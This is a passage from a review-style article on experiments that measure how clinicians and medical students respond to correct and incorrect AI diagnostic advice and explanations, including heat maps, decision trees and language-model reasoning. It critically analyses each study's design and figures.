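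Much of the research on explanations measures trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies in which practising clinicians evaluated explanations. Five found that explanations increased trust, three found no effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. All ten relied on what clinicians reported in surveys or interviews. None tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate, which depends on how often the AI is right.

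One study in the review looked at 41 physicians and pharmacists who were checking chemotherapy prescriptions. They were more inclined to accept the AI's recommendations when these came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In an earlier study by the same team, some clinicians skipped the explanations, and others read them only to confirm what they already thought. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that explanations are not a failsafe way to detect an algorithm's errors, because they may create excessive trust.

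Trust ratings are also weak evidence because clinicians tend to trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians gave the system an average trust score of 7.6 when they agreed with its diagnosis and 4.8 when they did not. The system's confidence made no difference to their trust, even when it was shown on the screen.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern among 12 British radiographers who interpret X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder. The radiographers trusted the AI more when its heat map matched the places where they had already found an abnormality, and when its diagnosis matched their own. They almost never said the AI would change their minds.

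If clinicians trust the AI more when it agrees with them, their trust will be high when both have made the same mistake. Shared mistakes may be common, as they were among the model's errors in the trial of lung pathologists. In these cases, no disagreement prompts the clinician to check the diagnosis again, and a familiar-looking explanation gives them another reason not to.

### Which explanations exposed which errors

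An explanation can reveal only the kinds of mistake it is able to show. Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues explored this in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) with ten British radiologists, who had an average of 14.7 years of experience. The radiologists staged lung cancers from PET-CT scans, which show both anatomy and the uptake of a radioactive sugar that tumours absorb. Staging means describing the extent of the tumour and whether it has spread to lymph nodes or distant organs.

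To stage a patient, a radiologist has to find the lesions and then apply the staging rules to them, and can make a mistake at either step. Each radiologist staged three patients, one with each of three explanations. They first gave their own answer, then saw the supposed AI's recommendation, then the explanation, and could revise their answer after each. A consultant radiologist had prepared the recommendations and explanations, and the team altered one recommendation per participant to provoke a disagreement.

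| Explanation | Errors it helped radiologists see | Radiologists who ranked it first |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Mistakes in finding lesions | 6 |
| Plot of the concepts the AI had learned | Staging criteria that were too simple, such as distance from the main tumour | 1 |
| Decision tree of the AI's staging rules | Mistakes in applying staging logic | 2 |

A radiologist could compare the heat map with the scan to see whether the AI had picked out the right lesions, but the map did not show how the AI had got from the lesions to a stage. The decision tree showed this but took more effort to read. The heat map's limitation helps to explain the weak results on mammograms, where radiologists had to use a heat map to spot an error in grading. It also suggests that any single type of explanation is of limited use, since a hospital seldom knows in advance which kind of mistake its system will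 make.

Explanations that exposed a flaw often received poor ratings. When an explanation accurately showed a faulty staging rule, radiologists tended to criticise the explanation as unclear or clinically irrelevant, particularly when it was the concept plot. In terms of the four steps, the explanation had revealed the error, but the radiologist had not recognised it as one. A developer who keeps the explanations that users like best could therefore discard the ones that best expose mistakes.

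Baskerville and colleagues conclude that all three explanations gave radiologists useful information for accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Their statistical test was easy to pass because it compared ratings on a five-point scale with the lowest possible score, so any rating of 2 or more counted in favour. The findings about errors come from interviews with radiologists who had seen each explanation once.

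Only one radiologist revised a staging after seeing an explanation. That does not prove the explanations were useless, since a radiologist who had already rejected a wrong recommendation had nothing to revise, and an explanation might have confirmed that decision. But the whole study had ten altered recommendations, and the experts had committed to an answer before the AI gave its own, so few people could have been misled by a wrong recommendation and then corrected by an explanation.

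## Wrong diagnoses with written reasons from language models

Heat maps, boxes and outlines direct a clinician to part of an image. A language model can give reasons for a diagnosis in sentences, citing a patient's fever, white-cell count and recent travel, and its explanation reads much like a colleague's note. In the United States, letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation can help exempt software from device regulation, and written reasons are an obvious way to provide that basis.

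### What a clinician can check

In principle, clinicians should catch more errors with written reasons than with heat maps, because an argument for a wrong diagnosis usually contains a fault. If the fault is a false statement, they can find it by checking the chart or a textbook.

Omissions are harder to spot. In the earlier example, "The patient has crushing chest pain and a raised troponin level, so a heart attack is likely," both findings could be correct, but the explanation could leave out that the patient's blood pressure is much lower in one arm than in the other. That difference suggests a tear in the aorta, which can also cause chest pain and a raised troponin level. Some of the drugs that doctors give for a heart attack could kill a patient with a torn aorta. A clinician who checks every statement in the explanation will find nothing wrong, and has to look at the rest of the chart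 to catch the error.

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each to fit the text before it. If it names a diagnosis first, it will then produce reasons that fit that diagnosis, even a false one. If it reasons step by step first, an early mistake can lead to a wrong diagnosis that still agrees with the reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 reason step by step through 20 radiology cases. It misdiagnosed four, and its explanation was wrong in all four. A wrong explanation helps clinicians who can find the fault in it, but not those who judge an argument by its consistency.

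Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer, which makes it a poor way to verify the model's reasoning.

Experimenters can use the same fluency to introduce errors deliberately. They can have a language model write reasons to fit any wrong diagnosis, whereas the explanations in the intensive-care simulation were fixed.

### Planted errors and physicians trained in AI

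In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, published in NEJM AI, Qazi and colleagues tested whether errors of this kind mislead physicians who have learned about the weaknesses of language models. They ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

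*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences, gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written vignettes. For each patient, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, conventional medical sources, or both. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive a set with errors planted in three of the six. The registration describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

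The main outcome in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025) was a score for reasoning. Physicians earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings for and against each one, for their leading diagnosis, and for proposing sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
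|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The wrong advice probably did more harm on the affected vignettes than these averages suggest. The averages appear to cover all six vignettes, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the planted errors made physicians about 37 points less likely to name the correct diagnosis, so they would have been right only a little more than half the time. Using ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups did so. The wrong advice is unlikely to have misled physicians who never looked at it, so accuracy probably fell even further among those who did.

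But these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, not with working unaided. If physicians without ChatGPT would have named the correct diagnosis in 76% of cases, the group that received planted errors did no worse overall than it would have with no AI, and the whole gap is a benefit to the other group. If they would have been right in 90% of cases, the whole gap is harm. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the trial had no unaided group to show where. The scoring adds to the problem, because physicians could earn points by copying the supporting findings and next steps from a good recommendation.

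The trial also had no group that saw the wrong diagnoses without reasons, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reasons. NEJM Clinician presents the trial as a question of how vulnerable physicians are to a "fluency trap", in which a language model's errors sound plausible. Fluency may have contributed, but wrong one-word results also misled participants in Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment. Spitzer and colleagues did include a group that saw diagnoses without step-by-step reasons, and their radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with or without those reasons.

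The trial also cannot show whether AI training helps, because every participant had it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. But even with 20 hours of training and the freedom to ignore the AI, physicians given flawed advice did much worse than those given sound advice.

### Misleading explanations for medical students

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main hospital rotations. Each answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The control group saw no explanations, the second group saw correct AI-generated explanations, and the third saw misleading ones.

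The explanations were similar in length and format. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that the misleading ones often started from accurate premises and drew a false conclusion, as in the example of the torn aorta. Each misleading explanation promoted a particular wrong option. The middle row of the table below combines the published error rate with the published share of errors that fell on that option.

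| Outcome | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Answers that matched the promoted wrong option | about 20% | about 23% | about 64% |
| Average confidence (three-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The students in the control group barely knew the answers. Guessing would have scored 20% if each question had five options, which is common in this exam. The misleading explanations lowered students' scores well below that by leading them to one wrong option. On the items with the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students who saw the explanations chose that option, compared with 18% of the control group. On the less persuasive items, the figures were 42% and 23%.

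Teng and colleagues emphasise that misleading explanations did serious harm while correct ones brought no significant gain. They conclude that AI falsehoods harm such learners more than correct guidance helps them. This conclusion is the weakest part of the study. Students who couldn't answer the questions on their own had little basis for telling a good argument from a bad one, so we would expect them to follow both kinds about equally. Yet they chose the promoted option about 64% of the time after a misleading explanation, and the right answer only 23% of the time after a correct one. The most likely reason is that the explanations differed in more than their correctness. For instance, the misleading ones may have argued for one option while the correct ones discussed the topic without pointing as plainly to the answer. If so, the study gives good evidence that a wrong argument can steer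 novices, but little evidence about whether bad explanations are inherently more powerful than good ones.

The effect on confidence is more convincing. Either kind of explanation raised students' confidence by about half a point, even when their answers were wrong. Students who read correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Those who read misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they could no longer use their own doubts to decide which answers to look up. The doctors in Gaube's 2021 X-ray experiment, by contrast, were less confident when they were wrong.

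This trial had a group without explanations, but it still cannot separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of the reasons given for it. Students learned which option the AI favoured from the misleading explanation itself, and the control group apparently saw neither an explanation nor an AI answer. A fourth group that saw only "The answer is C" would have shown how much the reasons added.

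Results from novices may not apply to practising doctors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a smaller pilot study, also found that students who had not begun clinical training did not reliably distinguish helpful AI influence from harmful influence. But in an experiment described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, convincing explanations for wrong answers reduced the accuracy of laypeople and not of physicians.

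### An assistant that listens to the consultation

Both of these trials used written vignettes and errors that had been deliberately written or altered. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied natural errors in a setting closer to a doctor's ordinary work. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients played by a language model. The researchers chose conditions that were hard to diagnose. The physician asked questions, requested simple examinations and then submitted up to three diagnoses.

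In 140 of the 260 consultations, the physician could see the output of a diagnostic assistant. It transcribed the conversation and displayed a changing list of possible diagnoses, each with a brief rationale, along with questions to ask and examinations to perform. In the other 120, the same assistant ran with its output hidden. The researchers could therefore compare how often physicians gave the assistant's wrong diagnosis with and without seeing it, which few studies of automation bias do.

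Overall, the assistant helped. After statistical adjustment, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. They also put the correct diagnosis first more often (57.0% compared with 47.8%), though that difference could be due to chance.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 57% of the time when they could see it and 40% of the time when they couldn't, so the 57% figure overstates how often the assistant misled them. Some diseases look alike, which could lead a physician and the assistant to the same mistake. The assistant also relied on the conversation alone, so a physician who pursued the wrong disease and asked only about its symptoms gave the assistant evidence only for that disease.

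After adjustment, the difference was 17.0 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8, p = 0.09). Cusacovich and colleagues therefore describe it as only a possible sign of over-reliance.

The published counts also allow an estimate of how often clinicians were correct when the AI suggestion was wrong. In the AI-assisted consultations, 79 first diagnoses were correct and 73 matched a correct suggestion, which leaves six that were correct despite a wrong suggestion. The same subtraction gives 14 for the consultations with hidden suggestions (61 minus 47). This assumes that a correct first diagnosis always counted as a match when the suggestion was also correct.

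| First diagnosis when the assistant's main suggestion was wrong | Suggestion visible | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the wrong suggestion | 29 (57%) | 19 (40%) |
| Correct | 6 (12%) | 14 (30%) |
| Wrong in another way | 16 (31%) | 14 (30%) |
| Total | 51 | 47 |

On these figures, physicians' accuracy on cases with a wrong suggestion fell from about 30% when they could not see the suggestion to about 12% when they could. The share of other mistakes hardly changed, so the extra diagnoses that matched the wrong suggestions seem to have replaced correct ones.

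Physicians also seem to have been influenced about equally by correct and incorrect suggestions. Showing the main suggestion raised the share of physicians who gave it as their first diagnosis by 18 points when it was correct (from 64% to 82%) and by 17 points when it was wrong. The brief rationales beside each suggestion evidently did little to help physicians tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The assistant improved accuracy overall because its suggestions were right more often than wrong.

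These findings rest on a few dozen consultations, in which the same 13 physicians and 40 cases recur. The two sets of wrong suggestions may also differ, because a physician who could see the assistant might ask different questions and so change what it suggested. Every suggestion came with a rationale, so the effect of the rationale cannot be separated from that of the diagnosis.

In a further analysis, physicians with the assistant were 7.7 points less accurate than those without it on the easiest quarter of cases. This may not show that AI advice disrupts sound judgment, because the researchers defined a case as easy if physicians without the assistant had done well on it. Nearly everyone had solved these cases unaided, so the assisted physicians could hardly do better, and any large difference had to be a drop.

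One of the three authors is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The physicians rated the assistant's usefulness 4.4 out of 5 on average.

### Reasoning about rare blood diseases

A study at West China Hospital in Chengdu, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), came closer to separating a language model's reasons from its diagnoses. It showed physicians the diagnoses first and the reasoning afterwards. The 28 participants ranged from doctors who had just finished residency to consultant haematologists. Each used hospital admission records to diagnose five real patients with different rare blood diseases.

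For each patient, the physician first made a diagnosis alone. The physician then saw ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, and gave a second diagnosis. Finally, the physician read the model's reasoning and analysis and gave a third. Physicians could not return to earlier pages.

The list of ten diagnoses significantly improved physicians' scores. Adding the reasoning brought no significant further gain. Most of the benefit came from reminding doctors of diseases they may see only a few times in a career, which a list can do without the reasoning.

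Yu and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors, calling the model's output "biased" whenever its ten diagnoses did not include the correct one, whatever the reason. In those cases, physicians' answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse than to improve (odds ratio 45.9). After physicians read the reasoning, the odds ratio was 54.2. The researchers concluded that wrong output markedly reduces the gains from AI and that further reasoning does not restore them.

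That conclusion is fair, but it mostly concerns a lack of benefit and does not show that physicians were misled. An answer counted as improved only if it went from incorrect to correct. A list of ten wrong diseases gives a physician almost no help in making that change, so a high odds ratio would be expected even if the list had no influence. A haematologist who was right at the start, saw ten wrong suggestions and kept the right answer would count as "unchanged", as would one who was wrong throughout. The paper reports that some answers got worse, but the odds ratios combine these with the unchanged ones.

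The 95% interval for the first odds ratio runs from about 6 to about 5,900. Such a wide interval suggests that almost nobody found the correct disease after seeing a list that lacked it. The data therefore cannot show whether the reasoning made the problem slightly better or worse.

The reasoning may also have failed to help more because of the last of the four steps than because of the first three. A physician could see that the model's reasoning fit the patient poorly and reject all ten diagnoses, but still not know which rare disease the patient had. Explanations may help more with common conditions, where a doctor who rejects the AI's answer usually has another in mind.

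Physicians rated the model's information much lower when the correct diagnosis was missing. They gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis, so the lower scores may reflect only hindsight rather than errors they had already noticed.

### Four ways to lay out the reasons

A better layout might help clinicians catch errors in written reasons, if they miss them because prose is hard to check. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a prototype conversational AI to test four layouts with 22 general practitioners in China. The AI explained each diagnosis with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or text with key phrases highlighted. Each doctor diagnosed 40 patients with lung lesions, choosing among three diseases, and had up to 90 seconds to study each case before seeing the AI's diagnosis and explanation. The researchers also made the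 AI wrong more often in half of the blocks of cases.

| Layout | Correct diagnoses | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 4.05 | 93 seconds |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 3.53 | 106 seconds |
| Table | 96.8% | 3.02 | 88 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 4.17 | 92 seconds |

The layout had no significant effect on accuracy, but it did affect trust. Doctors trusted highlighted text most and tables least, although they were about equally accurate with both. Highlighted text was also the most popular layout, partly because it was the most familiar from existing chatbots. The 2024 melanoma study found a similar gap between trust and accuracy.

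Lower AI reliability reduced doctors' accuracy from 97.5% to 95.5%, a statistically significant difference but only about nine diagnoses out of 440. Chu and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the cases with a wrong suggestion, but the totals limit how often the AI could have misled doctors. Doctors made about 20 mistakes in the less reliable blocks. If each of those blocks contained at least one wrong suggestion, doctors received at least 88 wrong suggestions and still reached the right diagnosis in at least three-quarters of those cases.

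This is far better than in most of the other experiments, probably largely because of the task. Doctors had only three options and time to study the case first, so they may have settled on the right answer before seeing the AI's output. The explanations may have helped too, but there is no way to tell because every doctor received one with every case. Accuracy this close to 100% also leaves little room for one layout to outperform another.

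Doctors took longer when the AI was less reliable. The increase was greatest with the decision tree, from 79 to 107 seconds, compared with 85 to 91 seconds with the table. Chu and colleagues suggest that doctors spent the extra time verifying the AI's recommendations. A decision tree may encourage this because it separates an argument into steps that a doctor can check one by one. In this experiment, however, the extra time did not produce a detectable gain in accuracy.

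The five studies differ in what they compare wrong advice with, so their effects are not directly comparable.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Source of the errors | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians with AI training | Error-free AI advice | Planted in three of six vignettes | Reasoning score 14.0 points lower; leading diagnosis correct 18.3 points less often |
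| Teng and colleagues | 111 medical students | No explanation | Planted in every misleading explanation | 9% correct, against 21% with no explanation; no significant gain from correct explanations |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 13 family physicians in 260 simulated consultations | The same assistant with its suggestions hidden | Natural | First diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 57% of cases, against 40% when hidden (adjusted p = 0.09) |
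| Yu and colleagues | 28 physicians, from recent residents to consultants | The same physicians before they saw the AI's output | Natural | Little or no improvement when the correct disease was missing from the list; reasoning did not change this |
| Chu and colleagues | 22 general practitioners | A more reliable AI, also with explanations | Planted at two different rates | 95.5% correct, against 97.5% with the more reliable AI; no significant effect of layout |

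## Experiments in which physicians resisted wrong written reasons

Neither Qazi's trial nor Teng's could separate the effect of written reasons from the effect of the diagnosis they supported. Two larger experiments included people who saw a diagnosis with little or nothing to justify it. In one, primary care physicians kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong, and in the other, radiologists were most accurate when a language model reasoned step by step.

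### Moles for lay people and rashes for physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran two experiments with photographs of skin. In the first, 623 lay people took a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most of the photographs in the second experiment showed one of four diseases: atopic dermatitis (eczema), pityriasis rosea (a rash that clears by itself), Lyme disease or cutaneous T-cell lymphoma (a cancer that appears in the skin).

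The diagnoses, including the wrong ones, were real outputs from image classifiers that the team had trained. The team chose the photographs so that the AI was wrong on two of the 12 for each lay person and on an average of 2.5 for each physician. Everyone saw the AI's diagnosis in one of four displays, assigned at random: the prediction and its confidence alone, a Grad-CAM heat map, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or written reasons. About half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's output. The others saw the output first, answered, and then reconsidered with it hidden.

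GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons. It received the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, with instructions to justify that diagnosis briefly, list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. The reasons therefore supported only one diagnosis and left out any doubts. GPT-4V was not told how the classifier had reached its diagnosis, so physicians could use the reasons to detect an error only if they didn't match the photograph.

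*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. Columbia DBMI's account of the published version matches the preprint's main results. It reports that written reasons raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady.

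| Display | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians' first choice, AI right or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 |

The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. Among lay people, written reasons produced both the largest gain and the largest loss. Taken alone, the difference between losses of 21.1 and 14.6 points could be due to chance (p = 0.108), but the gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written reasons than with the prediction alone (p = 0.032). Lay people who read reasons followed the AI more, whether or not it was correct.

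The reasons rarely contained invented signs. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V cited the mole's asymmetry. Harmless moles can be asymmetric too, but someone who has just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign cannot know how much weight to give it. When the AI was right, written reasons helped lay people more than heat maps did, even where dermatologists had rated the explanation poor, which suggests that lay readers could not tell good explanations from bad ones.

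Lay people's overall accuracy still rose, from 69.7% to 75.8%, because the AI was right on ten of every 12 photographs. Based on the averages in the table, written reasons would help lay people more than a bare prediction as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a wrong model hurts these users more than a right one helps them, and that the overall gain came from having very good models for the task.

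Physicians' results looked quite different. Their first choice was correct 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, none of the four displays changed their accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

Written reasons also helped physicians least overall, although the eight-point gap between them and the prediction alone could easily be due to chance. If the gap is real, physicians may have discounted the reasons whether the advice was right or wrong, and so resisted incorrect advice partly by ignoring some correct advice.

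One result does suggest that physicians thought about what they read. With written reasons, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI there was almost no relation (0.08). This better match persisted when the AI was wrong, while the other displays made the match worse. A physician whose confidence tracks accuracy knows when to ask a dermatologist, which is useful even if the diagnosis does not improve.

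### How much accuracy wrong advice could destroy

Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise works as a "cognitive firewall". They argue that lay people use the AI's explanation to form a belief, while physicians use it to check a hypothesis they already have. Xu told Zewe that this check is how physicians catch a bad explanation.

The physicians in this experiment were badly placed to catch anything that way, because the hypothesis they already had was wrong almost nine times out of ten. Their low accuracy also makes it very hard to see harm. Wrong advice reduces accuracy mainly by making people abandon correct answers, so the loss is roughly the share of people who were right unaided multiplied by the share of those who then switch. Lay people were right about 70% of the time, and a loss of 21.1 points means that they gave up about 30% of their correct answers. Physicians who were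 exactly as easy to mislead would have given up 30% of 11.5%, a loss of only about 3.5 points. (This assumes that both groups were about as accurate on the photographs the AI got wrong as on the rest.)

The experiment had almost no chance of detecting a loss that small. If physicians were split evenly, each of the eight combinations of display and order would have had about 20. The 20 who made their own diagnosis before reading written reasons would have seen about 50 wrong predictions in total, and would have first diagnosed about six of those cases correctly. If they lost correct diagnoses at the same rate as the lay people, they would have lost two. The experiment would therefore probably have found steady accuracy whether or not physicians were resilient.

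Accuracy also doesn't capture cases where the AI leads a physician from one wrong diagnosis to another. Suppose the photograph shows pityriasis rosea, a physician first calls it ringworm, and the AI wrongly suggests Lyme disease. If the physician switches to Lyme disease, the diagnosis and perhaps the prescription change, but accuracy stays the same. This cannot happen when there are only two options, as when a lay person chooses between melanoma and a harmless mole. Groh and colleagues counted such switches and found that primary care physicians with no correct diagnosis of their own made them 14% of the time.

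Indirect evidence suggests that Xu's physicians relied heavily on the AI. The share of photographs for which they included the correct disease among their three diagnoses rose by 43.5 points, from 16.1% to about 60%. The AI was right on about 80% of the photographs of the four main diseases, so physicians must have added the correct disease on more than half of the photographs where the AI named it. They may have been selective, since recognising a disease from its name is easier than thinking of it unprompted. But since they accepted so many correct suggestions of diseases they had not thought of, they probably accepted a fair number of wrong ones too.

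Accuracy was low partly because the physicians had to diagnose from a single photograph, without a patient history or a physical examination, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is a significant departure from practice. A physician who knew that the patient had pulled off a tick last week would do much better with Lyme disease. Physicians with such information would make more correct diagnoses that wrong advice could overturn, but they would also have more facts to check the written reasons against, so it is hard to say whether the harm would be larger or smaller in a clinic. Some of the low accuracy may also come from the recruits, whom the team found largely through online medical networks. The preprint's regression tables include an estimate for physicians aged under 18, so at least one person seems to have filled in the form carelessly.

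None of this shows that the physicians were misled. It leaves the claim of resilience largely untested.

### What the medical students add

The team saw part of this problem and gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Both groups faced the same diseases, typed free-text answers and were scored the same way, so this comparison avoids the objection that one group had two options and the other had hundreds. Students relied on the AI more than physicians did. Xu and colleagues report that the share of "deferential" participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 13.0 points.

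The definition of "deferential" weakens this result. It covers anyone who was wrong on every photograph that the AI got wrong, whether or not they gave the AI's answer. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of naming each disease would be wrong on two such photographs 78% of the time, and would then count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and had a 70% chance of being right on each photograph would be wrong on both only 9% of the time. The label therefore works tolerably for lay people judging moles, but among physicians and students it mostly applies to those who know little about rashes, and students can be expected to know less than physicians. The team adjusted for participants' self-rated knowledge of skin disease, which helps, but this is a rough measure of their ability to diagnose a photograph.

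The same circularity affects the finding that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with. The researchers took this to suggest that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but a definition of deference that also includes people with low skill would produce the same pattern even if it were false.

The student comparison also doesn't solve the problem of the low baseline, because it repeats the hard task with people who are probably worse at it. Giving physicians the lay people's task would have been more informative, since they would have started with many correct answers that wrong advice could change. Chanda's 2024 melanoma study comes close to this, and its clinicians agreed with about two-thirds of the system's wrong diagnoses. They would surely have made some of those mistakes by themselves, but the figures do not suggest that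 they were well protected against the system's errors.

### When the AI's diagnosis came first

The physicians who looked most resilient had committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Among those who judged first, the share of deferential physicians was smallest with written reasons, although the differences between displays were not significant. When physicians saw the AI's diagnosis first, that share rose by 19 points with written reasons, the largest increase for any display. Columbia DBMI reports the same pattern from the published version, with particularly strong deference when physicians saw the language model's reasons before forming a view.

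The flaw in the definition matters less here because the physicians in the two orders were equally skilled, apart from chance, so a label that partly measures skill should inflate both shares similarly. But with about 20 physicians in each group, the 19-point difference amounts to about four people and is uncertain by roughly 30 points either way. The main text of the preprint gives no significance test for it. Among lay people, putting the AI first raised the deferential share by an average of 8.4 points, which was also not significant, even though the groups were much larger.

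The order also made no detectable difference to final accuracy, for physicians or for lay people. The team nevertheless calls its result "clear evidence" that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This may be a good remedy, but four physicians are too few to provide clear evidence for it.

### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues studied 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases, using a few sentences about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The team left out cases that seemed too easy or too obscure, and removed the multiple-choice options so that radiologists had to type a diagnosis. The radiologists made 2,020 assessments in total.

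The team randomly assigned the physicians to work without AI or to see GPT-4's output in one of three formats, with its mistakes left in. One group saw GPT-4's ordinary answer, a single diagnosis with at most a brief rationale. Another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. The third saw step-by-step reasons leading to one diagnosis. The ordinary answer was close to a bare diagnosis, but it averaged 63 words, many of which restated the case, while the step-by-step reasons averaged 189.

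| Format | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 5.0 points | 75% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 2.5 points | 65% (first item) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

Only the 12.2-point gain was clearly more than chance (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). Physicians also did better with step-by-step reasons than with the bare answer, by 7.2 points, but that difference was barely significant (p = 0.040).

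The published figures imply that radiologists without AI were right between 60% and 68% of the time. They therefore had many correct diagnoses they could have abandoned, at least across the 20 cases, so the low-baseline objection is much weaker than it is for Xu's physicians. In the two groups that saw a single diagnosis, radiologists rejected about seven in ten of GPT-4's wrong ones. This is the better evidence that physicians can resist a language model's mistakes, including those presented with a long and orderly argument.

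The study would be even better if it reported radiologists' accuracy when GPT-4's advice was wrong, and how often radiologists without AI made the same mistakes as GPT-4. The team has made its data public, so anyone can calculate both.

### Whether the reasons helped radiologists catch errors

Spitzer and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. If they did, they would be the first good evidence that explanations work this way. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 30.6% of the time with a bare answer. The bare answer also included some wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation, and radiologists followed those 25.0% of the time. If reasons exposed errors, radiologists who read 189 words of faulty reasoning should have rejected more wrong diagnoses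 than those who read a short reply.

This comparison rests on small numbers. GPT-4 got four cases wrong when it gave step-by-step reasons, and the percentages are consistent with 28 of 92 decisions for those cases and 22 of 72 for the bare answer. A sample this small could miss a moderate benefit or harm. Still, because the two rates are about equal, the 12.2-point gain does not prove that radiologists had become better at spotting mistakes.

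Part of the gain came from GPT-4 being right more often. Asking a language model to reason step by step changes its answers as well as its explanations, and GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it did so, compared with 15 when it gave only an answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on its ranked list. If the cases are about equally hard, one more correct case can add at most five points to radiologists' accuracy. A more realistic figure is about three, which would explain less than half of the 7.2-point advantage over the answer alone. Three more correct cases could explain all of the 9.7-point advantage over the ranked list, although the list included the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases.

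To remove this difference, the team looked only at cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. The advantage of step-by-step reasons disappeared. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with them, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the bare answer and 77.6% without AI.

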